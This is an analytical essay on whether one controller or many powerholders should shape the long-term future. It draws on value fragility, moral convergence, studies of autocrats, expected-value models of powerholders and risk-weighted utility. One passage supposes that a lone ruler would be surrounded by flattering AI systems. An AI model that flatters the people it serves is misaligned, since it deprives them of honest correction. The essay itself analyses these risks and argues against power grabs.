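In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith worries that value may be fragile between people because the argument from extremal Goodhart is so general, with no obvious limit on how small a difference in values can be and still matter. People have similar bodies, genes and upbringings, but nobody has shown that this makes one person's ideal future good by another person's standards.

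Several of Carlsmith's friends have moral views that allow for futures Yudkowsky uses as warnings, such as repeating one perfect experience forever or spending eternity in a blissful simulation. If Yudkowsky is right about such futures, and these friends would keep their views after careful reflection, giving one of them control of the universe would be about as bad as giving it to a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips.

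People who are alike in most ways can still want opposite extremes. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care mainly about preventing suffering. The two groups often think in similar ways and read the same blogs, but with total control, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer to leave it empty. Selfish people can conflict even if they agree completely about what makes a life good, because each wants that life for themselves.

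Carlsmith uses the term *real-world divergence* for the claim that this problem affects actual people, even those who differ only slightly. This claim follows from two others that he separates, that value is fragile and that disagreement persists after reflection.

Carlsmith explores this view without endorsing it. He expects that a great many people, given total control, would not kill everyone and would make the future a nice place to live, which is far better than filling it with paperclips. If he is right, the worst outcomes are less of a worry, but a future that is nice to live in could still be far worse than a near-best one.

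One reader of the essay objected that if people with different values were so dangerous, ordinary population growth would be bad for everyone already alive. The reader doubted that anyone would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion, even though each person would have a larger share of power in the smaller world. This is a good reason not to fear ordinary people with different values, but it is less relevant to a controller who can rearrange galaxies, because the argument for fragility depends on extreme optimisation.

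Divided control isn't automatically better just because values diverge in the real world. If none of the powerholders has the right values, the universe might end up full of several worthless things, such as paperclips and staples, instead of one. Sharing power helps only if some of it goes to people with good enough values, or if sharing improves everyone's values.

A controller could avoid the problem by wanting other people to get what they want. Its ideal future would then depend on theirs, however different their tastes. Building an AI system to act on humanity's considered values would be one attempt at this. But the controller would have to keep this commitment however much it reflected, and accept uses of the universe that it considered poor.

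### Would reflection bring people together?

Optimists deny that moral differences would survive reflection. Much apparent moral disagreement is really about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia, for example, only because they expect different consequences. Other disagreements come from mistakes in reasoning that people would recognise if someone pointed them out. Superintelligent advisers could correct both kinds of error. Forethought expects that each person could run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting millions of years. A dictator with such advisers might work out what is truly valuable, come to care about it and achieve it.

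The dictator would need to want to do whatever is best. Someone who helps the poor for that reason would switch if they learned that something else would do more good, but someone who simply wants to help the poor would carry on. Only the first motive makes moral discoveries useful. Forethought therefore asks whether people's views would become accurate and also move them to act. If nobody knows who the dictator will be, both would have to be true of most people.

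Today's broad agreement on the value of health, wealth and freedom is weak evidence that a single controller would aim at the right target, because these things are useful for almost any goal. People also have reasons to conform. For example, the Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the United States government put it under intense pressure, and in 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against the practice. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

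People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Forethought compares them to walkers who have gone only 10 metres from the same starting point. Two walkers whose directions differ by one degree are 17 centimetres apart after 10 metres, but about 1.7 miles apart after 100 miles. The comparison assumes that nothing pulls the walkers back together, which optimists deny.

Past moral progress may not be evidence of such a pull, because people naturally approve of the values they grew up with, and liberal values might have spread because they suited industrial economies or because powerful countries promoted them. Forethought also notes that progress has often depended on victims who could protest. Humans slaughter about 200 million chickens a day, and chickens can't campaign against it. Digital servants designed to enjoy serving wouldn't protest either.

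Good advice may not help a ruler who doesn't want it. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to achieve their aims rather than whether those aims are mistaken. Many people would also refuse to obey their wiser selves. For example, you might suspect that years of ethical study would persuade you not to spend money on a birthday present for your partner, but buy one anyway. Arguments that took millions of years to work out might also mean as little to a ruler as arguments about online privacy would have meant to a Sumerian priest.

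Great wealth could make altruism easier, since a ruler with every personal comfort would have plenty left over. But Forethought's evidence suggests that having more than you need doesn't reliably make you generous. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away only about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. This is weak evidence of what a ruler with galaxies to spare would do, because billionaires may be unusual people and many plan to give later.

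### If there are moral truths

The optimists' case is strongest if moral realism is true, because there would then be a single moral truth for everyone to find. Forethought agrees that realism would make convergence more likely, but it expects the truth to seem very strange to most people, perhaps even alien. What morality requires may not be close to what anyone already wanted to do.

Philosophers disagree about whether moral beliefs motivate people by themselves. *Internalists* think that sincerely believing an act is wrong always gives you some motivation to avoid it. If so, a ruler who learned the moral truth would have some motivation to act on it, but a ruler who foresaw this could choose not to learn it. People who dislike lectures about giving to charity may be avoiding moral knowledge in a similar way. *Externalists* think that a person can believe an act is wrong and feel no reluctance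 to do it. In that case, the ruler could know what would make the future best and still do something else.

These possibilities don't show that a ruler would probably ignore the truth. A person who already wants to do whatever is best has no reason to avoid learning what that is, and would act on it whichever theory of motivation is right. So the argument depends on how many potential rulers are like that. Forethought thinks few people today act as though they were profoundly ignorant about morality and keen to learn.

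People might also learn moral truth through experience. On one view, goodness is a property of some conscious experiences, and having such an experience inclines you to believe that it is good. A ruler could then discover the best experiences by trying them. Forethought takes this view seriously but points out that the very best experiences might be so alien that a human could have them only by ceasing to be human, just as a bat couldn't know what it is like to be a person while remaining a bat.

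### If there are no moral truths

If there are no moral truths, values can only be right by someone's standards. On the simplest version of this view, a future is better if you now prefer it, so a controller has the right values only if it shares your current preferences. If the standard is instead what you would prefer after ideal reflection, a controller could have the right values as long as you and it would reach the same preferences after such reflection.

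Forethought thinks a single controller is unlikely to aim at the right target because ethics has too many *free parameters*, questions that neither logic nor evidence can settle. Two people who both became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences are best, and which physical structures produce those experiences most efficiently. People with other views would have to decide how much weight to give to beauty or knowledge, and how quickly the value of each levels off. There are also free parameters in how people reflect, such as how far they trust intuitions over simple theories and how much change in their own values they accept.

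A hypothetical calculation shows how much depends on the strength of shared human tendencies. Suppose there are 50 such questions, and two people must agree on all of them for either to value the other's ideal future highly.

| Chance of agreeing on each question | Chance of agreeing on all 50 |
|---|---|
| 50% | almost none |
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 61% |

The calculation treats the questions as independent. If a few deep attitudes determined most of people's answers, complete agreement would be more common. Forethought is surely right that there are many questions, but we can't infer from that alone how similar the answers would be. People also needn't agree on every question if some differences reduce value only slightly, so the argument from free parameters relies on value being fragile.

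### Three ways convergence could turn out

Forethought distinguishes three possibilities, each assuming good conditions for reflection:

- *Almost no agreement.* Beings with different starting preferences hardly ever end up with the same values.
- *Agreement among humans only.* People generally agree with one another, while aliens and AI systems generally don't agree with them.
- *Broad agreement.* A fairly high proportion of humans, aliens and AI systems all reach the same values.

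Of the three possibilities, many people find it most natural that only humans would agree. This would also suit a defender of human dictatorship, who could then trust almost any thoughtful person with the universe, but not a machine. Narrower versions have similar appeal. If only the followers of one religion would ever agree, for example, they might want one of their own in charge.

Forethought doubts this middle possibility because human nature seems too weak to produce it. Shared preferences can lead people to similar foods or houses. But if a near-best future requires one exact arrangement of matter out of astronomically many, expecting shared preferences to identify it is like expecting two people to choose the same needle from an enormous haystack. People would need something outside human nature to guide them, such as overwhelmingly strong arguments for one view, and those arguments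 should also persuade many aliens and AI systems.

This reasoning works only if the target is extremely narrow. If rough agreement about happiness, freedom and friendship were enough to reach a near-best future, people's common nature might lead them to agree that much. It might also help that human brains produce pleasure and pain in much the same way, although people who redesigned their own minds would gradually lose that similarity.

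If Forethought is right, being human gives a single controller no great advantage over an AI system. Both would probably aim at the wrong target if there were almost no agreement, and either might find the right one if agreement were broad. MacAskill adds a more personal reason to focus on broad agreement. He would have less to lose in a world without convergence, because he expects his considered preferences there would be closer to common sense and less concerned with distant galaxies.

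### Who would end up in charge

Even if many people would make good controllers, the process that puts someone in charge may not select one of them. Forethought warns that many ways of concentrating power favour the wrong people. A coup, for example, rewards people willing to break promises and use force.

Suppose that 1% of potential leaders are ruthless, and that ruthless leaders are 20 times as likely as others to win total control. The chance that the winner is ruthless is then

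(0.01 × 20) / (0.01 × 20 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 17%

These invented numbers show how a rare trait can become common among winners. Selection could also make good traits rarer among them. For example, people who are unsure of their values, and so most willing to keep reflecting, may be the least willing to seize control of the world.

A society that tried to choose its controller carefully would have to judge the candidates by their words and past behaviour, and those who most wanted power would have the strongest reason to appear wise and kind. By Goodhart's law, the candidate who seems best out of thousands may just be the best at seeming good. Past behaviour is also limited evidence, because no candidate has ever had total power, and power may change people.

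### Keeping the right aim

A controller that starts with the right values also has to keep them. Suppose that each transfer of power has a 90% chance of preserving the right values and that nobody recovers them once they are lost. After ten transfers, the chance that the right values survive is 0.9^10, or about 35%. A controller could avoid this risk by living forever or by using technology to make its values permanent, an example of *lock-in*. But lock-in would also preserve any mistakes in those values.

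If value is fragile, a controller who is sure of its present values will be tempted to lock them in early, because by those values even a small later change could destroy nearly all value. It therefore has a reason to stop reflecting, even though further reflection might reveal an error. Confident rulers are also the most likely to act quickly. A controller who wants to do whatever is best, but suspects that it doesn't yet know what that is, has a reason to wait.

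The people around a ruler may reinforce this confidence. Forethought expects that someone who took over the world alone would be surrounded by yes-men who depended on the ruler for everything, and possibly by flattering AI systems. A small group with a single ideology could have a similar problem. Several powerholders with different outlooks could challenge one another as equals, but only if they spent time together rather than just with their own friends and flatterers.

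Mill made the classic case for open disagreement in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that people are entitled to act on a belief only because others have been free to refute it, and that anyone who silences an opinion assumes their own infallibility. His most telling example is the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius. Mill considered him perhaps the best and most enlightened man of his time, yet Marcus allowed the persecution of Christians because he sincerely believed their religion would damage society. Mill's point was that even a wise and well-meaning ruler can suppress the people who might correct him.

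Mill also thought that when nobody challenges a true belief, people keep repeating the words but forget the reasons for it, and eventually lose much of its meaning. A civilisation founded on the right values could drift in this way without noticing.

A modern ruler might try to replace human opponents with AI systems. Forethought imagines "superreflectors", powerholders who tell their AI systems to build the strongest case for every known set of values and to invent millions more. A single ruler who did this could hear better arguments than any group of rivals would produce. Mill held that people need to hear objections from those who really believe them, but an AI system might argue as forcefully as a believer. The harder problem is that the ruler could switch the AI system off. Rivals with power of their own can keep objecting after the ruler has stopped listening, and people with rare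 values can develop and defend those values without the ruler's permission.

With no rivals to challenge it, a single controller will have its mistakes corrected only if it wants them corrected. Having rivals wouldn't guarantee correction, since they may all share the same mistake or care more about winning than about being right.

### Evidence from earthly rulers

There is some historical evidence on how much a powerful ruler's qualities matter. Economists have studied this mainly by looking at effects on economic growth, which is much easier to measure than moral value.

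Comparing growth under different rulers can mislead, because economic crises often bring down governments. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, therefore studied leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. For each of 57 usable cases between 1945 and 2000, they compared average growth in the five years before the death with that in the five years after, and asked whether the changes were larger than usual for that country.

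The changes were larger. Jones and Olken estimate that a ruler one standard deviation better than another raises annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points. Among autocrats the effect is 2.1 points, enough to make a country about 50% richer after 20 years than it would otherwise have been. They found no detectable effect among democratic leaders. Among autocrats, the effects were strongest where no political parties or legislatures restrained the ruler. The unusual changes disappeared when they shifted the comparison to five or six years before each death, which suggests that the deaths caused them.

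Growth sometimes changed sharply after a leader died. In the study's data, China's economy grew by 1.7% a year under Mao and by 5.9% a year afterwards. But across all 57 deaths, the average change in growth was close to zero. The study therefore shows that it matters who rules without restraint, but it gives no reason to expect that the ruler will be good.

In *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, Rizio and Skali (2020) looked directly for good autocrats, using records of 1,268 leaders in 133 countries from 1858 to 2010. They counted a leader as an autocrat if the country's democracy score averaged below 6 during their rule, on a scale from −10 to 10. Economic growth averaged 2.0% a year under democratic leaders and 1.1% under autocrats.

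They then compared growth under each autocrat with the worldwide average. By chance alone, their test would label 2.5% of autocrats unusually good for growth and 2.5% unusually bad. It labelled 3.3% good, which is close enough to 2.5% to be luck, and 6.8% bad, which is too many to be luck. Even the good ones don't seem to deserve much credit, because growth was no higher after they took office than before. Growth fell after the bad ones took office.

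A weakness of this comparison is that a country at war, or with few schools and roads, may be more likely both to have an autocrat and to grow slowly. Comparing growth before and after each ruler took office reduces this problem, but rulers tend to take power at unusual times.

Researchers disagree about how much rulers matter. According to Rizio and Skali, the economist William Easterly found in 2011 that the quality of leaders varied less in autocracies than in democracies. This is hard to reconcile with the evidence from deaths in office. Easterly and Steven Pennings concluded in 2017 that national leaders in general are unimportant for growth.

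These studies provide little evidence about who should control the long-term future. A ruler could double a country's income and still have terrible values, or slow its growth for good moral reasons. The studies also concern typical rulers, while premise 4 requires only one exceptional controller. A sample of a few hundred autocrats can't rule out a kind of person who appears once in a million. Past dictators were also mortal, relied on human officials, ran only part of one planet and had no superintelligent advisers.

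Past autocrats also rarely had fully unified control. Rizio and Skali describe a model by the economists Timothy Besley and Masayuki Kudamatsu in which an autocrat governs well when the group that put them in power is strong enough to remove them. If the model is right, some of the most successful autocracies succeeded because their rulers could be removed, a threat that a controller of the whole future would never face.

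## How expected value changes with the number of powerholders

Institution designers don't know in advance which people will turn out to have the right values, so choosing between one powerholder and many means choosing between gambles. *The value of moral diversity* (Forethought, April 2026) compares these gambles with a simple model that it credits to MacAskill.

The model takes the correct moral view to be linear, so almost everything at stake lies in distant galaxies. It has three kinds of powerholder:

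- *Bodhisattvas*, named after the Buddhist ideal of a person devoted to the good of all, have the right values. They want to fill as much of the universe as possible with varied, flourishing beings.
- *Rivals* also want as many galaxies as they can get, but for something the right values count as worthless, such as copies of themselves.
- *Easygoers* want a common-sense utopia nearby and care little about the rest of the universe.

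Suppose an auction allocates space. Easygoers bid up the price of the Milky Way and its neighbours, but distant galaxies stay cheap, and bodhisattvas and rivals buy them all. If the two groups are equally rich on average, B bodhisattvas and R rivals achieve a value of

B/(R + B)

If there are no bodhisattvas or rivals, the value is 0, because nobody puts the distant galaxies to good use.

### From one powerholder to a million

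Let each powerholder independently have a probability p of being a bodhisattva and q of being a rival. The chance that at least one of N powerholders wants the distant galaxies is 1 − (1 − p − q)^N. Anyone who wants them is a bodhisattva with probability p/(p + q), so that is also the share bodhisattvas can expect to get. The expected value of the future is therefore

E(N) = p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)^N]

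The table gives the results when 1 person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva.

| Powerholders | Rivals equally rare (q = 0.0001) | Rivals common (q = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 0.43 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.001 |

A single random controller achieves p on average, and a very large group achieves p/(p + q), which is 1/(p + q) times as much. If rivals are as rare as bodhisattvas, with p = q = 1/10,000, the group achieves 5,000 times as much.

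The whole gain from dividing power comes from easygoers giving up distant galaxies. On average, bodhisattvas hold a share p of all power, however many powerholders there are. If everyone kept an equal share of every galaxy and used it in their own way, the expected value would be p whether there was one powerholder or a million. Trade changes this because a bodhisattva with a ten-thousandth of the power can buy half of the distant galaxies from easygoers, who don't want them. If there were no easygoers, p + q would equal 1 and dividing power would gain nothing.

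A single easygoing ruler wouldn't want the distant galaxies either, and might let an enthusiastic subject have them. The model leaves out this possibility. If it happened reliably, one easygoing ruler could do as well as a large group. But the subject would have nothing to offer in return, and the ruler could take the galaxies back.

The model also bears on step 5, the claim that pluralistic control gives up the chance of a near-best future. A future is near-best here if bodhisattvas get at least 90% of the distant galaxies. With both groups at 1 in 10,000, a random controller has a 0.01% chance of producing such a future. The chance peaks at about 25% with some 7,000 powerholders, the group size most likely to include a bodhisattva and no rival. With a million powerholders it is practically zero, because there will be about 100 of each. So in this case a group of several thousand is far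 more likely to produce a near-best future than a random controller is. A group of a million gives up that chance for a fairly reliable 0.5, which is a higher expected value and should suit a risk-averse evaluator.

### When rivals are common

If a tenth of powerholders are rivals, dividing power achieves much less. The limit falls to

0.0001/(0.0001 + 0.1) ≈ 0.001

and about 30 powerholders are enough to get almost all of that. A controller with a better than 0.1% chance of having the right values would then have a higher expected value than any number of randomly chosen powerholders. When rivals are as rare as bodhisattvas, the controller would need a better than 50% chance. In general, the break-even chance against a very large group is p/(p + q).

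Either way, the process that picks the controller has to make bodhisattvas 1/(p + q) times as common among winners as in the population. That factor is 10 when q = 0.1 and 5,000 when q = 0.0001. A process that favours ruthless people may well make bodhisattvas rarer among winners than in the population.

Forethought expects rivals to be roughly as rare as bodhisattvas, because both need an unusual interest in distant galaxies and distant times. But an earlier guess in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points to the higher figure. The guess is that altruists are ten times as common among people with linear preferences as in the whole population. About a tenth of the population would then have linear preferences, so p + q would be about 0.1, and the expected value with a large group in control would be only about ten times that with a random controller.

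Value fragility also suggests there will be more rivals. If slightly different values are enough to make someone's ideal future worthless, most people who care about distant galaxies will be rivals, since there are many more ways to be slightly wrong than to be right. So while fragility makes precise steering necessary, it also makes a large group less likely to provide it. This lowers the standard a controller has to meet, though it doesn't make the controller's values more accurate.

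A society able to choose a good controller could use the same method to choose a group. Suppose careful selection raises the rate of bodhisattvas from 0.0001 to 0.001 and leaves a tenth of candidates as rivals. With this selection, a single controller has an expected value of 0.001 and a large group has about 0.01. To justify a single controller, the selectors would need to know of one outstanding candidate and be much less sure of everyone else.

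The break-even chance also depends on rivals' futures being worth exactly 0. If they were worth 0.05 when judged by the right values, a large group with q = 0.1 would achieve about 0.051. A controller who would otherwise be an easygoer would then need more than a 5% chance of being right, rather than 0.1%. If rivals' futures were worth −0.01, the large group would average about −0.009 and a random controller about −0.0009. Selling distant galaxies to whoever wants them most multiplies losses by the same factor as gains, which is a serious problem if some buyers want to create suffering.

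When rivals are common but everyone gives a little weight to the same good aim, funding moral public goods could raise the value of a divided future well above these figures.

### How common the right values are

Forethought estimates p by multiplying three proportions. Between 0.1% and 50% of people might be committed enough to spend most of their resources doing as much good as they can. Of those, 10% to 50% might reflect in the right way, and of those, 1% to 100% might start from the right moral intuitions. The product ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 4.

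Such a wide range makes the best number of powerholders hard to calculate, but expected value still follows a simple pattern. Suppose p is spread evenly across the range on a logarithmic scale, so that it is as likely to be between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. If q always equals p, one powerholder gives an expected value of about 0.02, ten give about 0.09, and each further tenfold increase up to 100,000 adds about 0.09 more. A million powerholders give about 0.50. Going from one powerholder to a thousand therefore adds about as much expected value as going from a thousand to a million.

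The lower end of the range may be too optimistic. It assumes that at least 1 in 100 of the people who are committed and reflect properly have the right starting intuitions, but the proportion could be far smaller if a near-best future depends on dozens of questions that reflection doesn't settle. The estimate is also about people alive today, and Forethought notes that new technology might turn easygoers into rivals by letting individuals benefit personally from vast resources.

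### Powerholders who could destroy everything

Adding powerholders also raises the chance that one of them is dangerous. Forethought adds *destroyers*, any one of whom would reduce the value of the future to 0. A destroyer might start a race for space that wastes most of its resources, or trigger *vacuum decay*, a hypothetical collapse of the present state of empty space that would spread outward and destroy everything it reached. Some might want such an outcome for its own sake, while others might threaten it to extort concessions and then carry out the threat.

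If each powerholder is a destroyer with probability d, the expected value becomes

E(N) = p/(p + q) × [(1 − d)^N − (1 − p − q − d)^N]

The expression (1 − d)^N is the chance of having no destroyers. The part after it subtracts the cases in which everyone is an easygoer. The number of powerholders that gives the highest expected value is approximately

ln[1 + (p + q)/d]/(p + q)

With bodhisattvas and rivals both at 1 in 10,000, the results are:

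| Destroyers | Best number of powerholders | Expected value at that number | Expected value with a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | about 5,500 | 0.19 | almost 0 |
| 1 in a million | about 26,500 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 1 in 100 million | about 49,500 | 0.50 | 0.495 |

The best number of powerholders changes only ninefold when the rate of destroyers changes 10,000-fold. With few powerholders, there is probably no bodhisattva yet, so a destroyer has little value to ruin. Once a bodhisattva is likely, each additional powerholder adds much less value but brings the same risk. Forethought makes what it calls a "wild guess" that the destroyer rate is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million. Under that assumption, it finds that adding powerholders raises expected value up to about 10,000 powerholders and lowers it after that.

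If all 8 billion people alive today were powerholders, there would be about 80 destroyers even at the lowest of these rates, and disaster would be almost certain under the model. But the model treats all destroyers as equally able to do harm, however little power they have, and someone with an eight-billionth of the world's resources is unlikely to be able to destroy a universe.

Forethought thinks it rather unlikely that any single powerholder could do this much damage. The most plausible case is someone who leaves for a distant part of space and works in secret, but the others could anticipate this and bar anyone from leaving the solar system without verifiable commitments. They would need joint control over departures, but they wouldn't all have to agree about what to do with the galaxies.

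### The best number, and how far to trust it

Forethought also considers how powerholders could improve one another's values. Having equals who disagree provides most of its benefit once there are 10 to 100 powerholders. Larger groups are more likely to include a superreflector, meaning someone who has AI systems argue for every known set of values. If between 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000 people would do this, adding powerholders helps until there are about 10,000.

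| What additional powerholders provide | Where the gain levels off |
|---|---|
| Equals who challenge one another | 10 to 100 |
| A superreflector | 10,000 |
| A bodhisattva | 100,000 to 1 million |
| Enough people to fund moral public goods | 1 million |

Combining these with the risk from destroyers, Forethought estimates that the best number of powerholders is between 10,000 and a million. It concludes that a coup by a small group with powerful AI would be much worse than a more gradual concentration of power, such as through growing wealth inequality. That follows from the pattern of gains, because a coup could leave the world with one powerholder or ten, while even a very unequal economy would probably leave many thousands.

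The range assumes that powerholders differ from one another as much as two randomly chosen living people do, but people who seize power together are usually much more alike. Suppose a thousand employees of one company take over, and they form ten equal-sized factions, each with a single set of values. With bodhisattvas and rivals at 1 in 10,000, the expected value is then about 0.001, as it would be for ten powerholders, rather than the 0.09 for a thousand independent ones.

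The calculation also leaves out the unfairness of concentrated power and the bad character of many people who obtain it. Forethought thinks the case for diversity is probably stronger still if the correct moral view has diminishing returns. For these reasons, its best guess is that the ideal number of powerholders is above the range it calculated. The exact figures deserve little weight because they depend on guesses that span several orders of magnitude. The result that a single randomly chosen powerholder does badly is more reliable, and it fails mainly when rivals' futures are worse than nothing.

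### If nobody has the right values

All the gains so far depend on p being high enough for the group to include a bodhisattva. Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, considers what happens if the group doesn't include one. He defines *multipolar value fragility* as the claim that if many agents intensely optimise the future together, and each has values at least slightly different from yours, you should by default expect the result to be worth very little by your standards.

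He gives two ways this could happen. The agents might bargain until they act like a single agent whose goals combine all of theirs, and there is no particular reason for the combination to match your values. Or they might divide the universe and fill it with several worthless things instead of one.

Many people nevertheless feel that a balance of power would help even if no powerholder shared their values. Carlsmith looks for a strong reason to think so and doesn't find one. Competition might prevent the most extreme optimisation by stopping every agent from getting more than, say, 90% of what it could have had, but he can't think of a convincing example and points out that agents always optimise within some limits. Agents that live side by side might also produce something healthier than a set of separate territories. He thinks that idea deserves more work, though it isn't clear why the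 result would be good by the standards of someone with no power.

As with a single controller, the most promising way to avoid this problem is for powerholders to care about what other people want. They could also make credible commitments to share resources with people outside their group. Both help much less if your values are linear, because a small share of the universe then gives you only a small share of the value.

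In the model's terms, Carlsmith's worry is that p may be almost zero. If only 1 person in 100 billion had the right values, giving power to everyone alive would still leave only about an 8% chance of including one. But a single controller chosen at random would have only a 1 in 100 billion chance of having the right values. Multipolar value fragility therefore supports unified control only by someone whose values you already know to be right, and most people would see themselves as the obvious candidate.

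### Seeking power for yourself

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* questions whether you should gain as much power as you can if nobody else will ever aim at what you care about. It numerically compares a world in which almost nobody's values converge with one in which a fairly large share of people, aliens and AI systems reach the same values.

In the world without convergence, a person whose share of all power grows a hundredfold, from a billionth to a ten-millionth, gains only about a millionth of what total control would be worth to them. That is ten times their new share, as in the model when a tenth of people want distant galaxies and the rest sell theirs.

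In the world with convergence, the essay supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of survival and that a surviving future is worth 0.1 on average. Raising the chance of survival by 1 in 100,000 would add

0.00001 × 0.1 = 0.000001

which already equals the gain from seeking power. Raising the average value of surviving futures by a millionth would add almost as much. The essay expects that a person who devoted their life to either task could do better than this. If you think the two worlds are equally likely, you should work on the shared future.

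This reply is convincing for almost everyone, but the essay makes an exception for people who could multiply their power enormously. Such people may exist, and Forethought has separately warned that unconstrained control over sufficiently powerful AI could give one person or a small group a decisive strategic advantage.

In the world without convergence, a leader with a 1% chance of gaining total control has an expected gain of 0.01 from trying, by the leader's own standards. That is 10,000 times the ordinary person's gain, and even a 1 in 10,000 chance would be worth 100 times the ordinary person's gain. To match the 0.01 gain by ordinary means in the world with convergence, the leader would have to raise the average value of surviving futures from 0.1 to 0.1125. So the numerical reply fails for the few people best placed to act on the argument.

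Some of the gap closes once we include what else such a leader could do. A person close to total control could probably also negotiate a fair division of space, or strengthen the institutions that let people correct their mistakes, and might therefore improve the shared future far more than an ordinary person could. Failed attempts also have costs. If a failed bid for power lowered humanity's chance of survival by 10 percentage points, then in the world with convergence the attempt would have an expected cost of

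0.99 × 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 0.01

and would cancel the gain if the two worlds were equally likely and success brought no benefit in the world with convergence. A leader with a better chance of success, or more confidence that values never converge, could still find that the numbers favoured the attempt. MacAskill's further point, that he would have less to lose in a world without convergence, is about his own preferences, and a leader with grand plans for distant galaxies needn't share it.

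But the 0.01 is a gain only by the leader's standards. If a hundred leaders with incompatible values made the same calculation, each would expect a gain that the other ninety-nine regarded as worthless. Someone who doesn't know which leader, if any, has the right values can't assume that the winner does, because the chance of that depends on how the winner is selected. Everyone else therefore has good reason to stop a leader's attempt to take control, including people who would make one themselves if they could.

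## How much upside a risk-averse evaluator should give up

A sure 0.1 has the same expected value as a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. Many people would prefer the sure 0.1, and a society that can choose its controller only once has a good reason to be careful. How much expected value it should give up for safety depends partly on why it dislikes the gamble.

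### Two reasons to dislike a gamble

The familiar reason is *diminishing returns*, which means that each extra unit of something good adds less value than the one before. Suppose the best feasible future contains 100 units of good things, and value grows with the square root of the amount. A sure 25 units is then worth √25/√100 = 0.5, exactly as much as a 50–50 gamble between 100 units and none. The gamble offers twice as many units on average, so an evaluator who values the two options equally would seem very cautious to someone who counted units.

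But the value of 0.5 already includes that caution, because the scale assigns 0.5 to any future exactly as good as that gamble. If the evaluator took the square root again, 25 units would score 0.71 and seem as good as a 71% chance of 100 units, which contradicts the judgement that produced the 0.5. Adjusting values for diminishing returns on a scale defined by gambles counts the same caution twice.

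The other reason is *risk weighting*, which means giving worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would justify. A person can do this even when every unit is worth the same. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, gives the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher who enjoys each new species as much as the last. She can visit a nature reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species, or one where she has an equal chance of seeing 100 or none. The second offers 50 on average, but choosing the first seems quite rational.

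Diminishing returns probably can't explain all ordinary caution. *On Risk and Rationality* (2014) points to a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin, which shows that if diminishing returns were the whole explanation, people who turn down small bets would also have to turn down absurdly good large ones. For example, someone who would refuse a 50–50 bet to lose $100 or win $110 at any level of wealth would also have to refuse a 50–50 bet to lose $1,000 or win any amount.

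### Buchak's formula

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed the best-known theory of risk weighting, *risk-weighted expected utility*, in her book *Risk and Rationality* (2013). Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, explains it by building up the value of a gamble from its worst outcome. Let the possible values be u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ … ≤ uₙ, and let Pᵢ be the probability of getting at least uᵢ. The gamble's value is then

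REU = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

The evaluator is sure to get at least u₁, and each further term adds a possible improvement. The *risk function* r sets the weight of each improvement based on the chance of receiving it. It never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², an improvement with a 50% chance gets a weight of only 25%.

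In Buchak's example, a person can take a dull job worth 4 or join a start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of being worth 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. Its expected value is 4.01, slightly more than the dull job. With r(p) = p², it is worth

1 + 0.8² × 3 + 0.3² × 2 + 0.01² × 1 ≈ 3.10

so the cautious person takes the dull job.

A person who squares probabilities ranks a gamble by the average result of playing it twice and keeping the worse result. This is because the chance that two independent tries both reach some level is the square of the chance that one does.

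The theory can also explain a common pattern of choices called the *Allais paradox*. Most people prefer a sure $1 million to an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. However we value the three sums, these choices can't both maximise expected value. With r(p) = p², the theory allows both if, for example, $5 million is worth twice as much as $1 million. The sure million then scores 1 and the gamble 0.99, while the 10% chance of $5 million scores 0.02 and the 11% chance of $1 million scores 0.012.

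These choices violate independence, one of the four conditions behind the 0-to-1 scale, which creates a second danger of double counting. Suppose someone who squares probabilities placed futures on the scale using their own preferences between gambles. They would give a future with a sixth as much good as the best a value of 0.41, because 0.41² is about 1/6, and that value would already include their risk weighting. The values therefore have to be based on something other than these preferences. On a linear view, they can be shares of the good in the best feasible future, and the calculations that follow use these shares.

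### The price of a sure result

In the example with five large decisions, a single controller of random quality U produced a future worth U^5, with an average of 1/6. With r(p) = p², the certainty equivalent is the area under the squared chance of exceeding each value x:

∫₀¹ (1 − x^(1/5))² dx = 1 − 5/3 + 5/7 = 1/21 ≈ 0.048

The evaluator would swap this controller for any guaranteed result above 1/21, so they would give up as much as 71% of its expected value to avoid the risk.

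Suppose pluralistic control guarantees a value v, while a controller would bring about the best feasible future with probability q and a future worth 0 otherwise. The controller is better only if q² is greater than v, so q has to exceed √v rather than v. If v is 1/6, the controller needs about a 41% chance of success, rather than about 17%.

These results depend on how cautious the evaluator is. The table compares several risk functions by the total weight each gives to the worse half of outcomes relative to the better half.

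| Risk function | Weight of worse half | Certainty equivalent of U^5 | Expected value given up | Chance needed against a sure 1/6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1 | 0.167 | none | 17% |
| p^1.5 | 1.8 | 0.085 | 49% | 30% |
| p² | 3 | 0.048 | 71% | 41% |
| p^2.58 | 5 | 0.026 | 84% | 50% |

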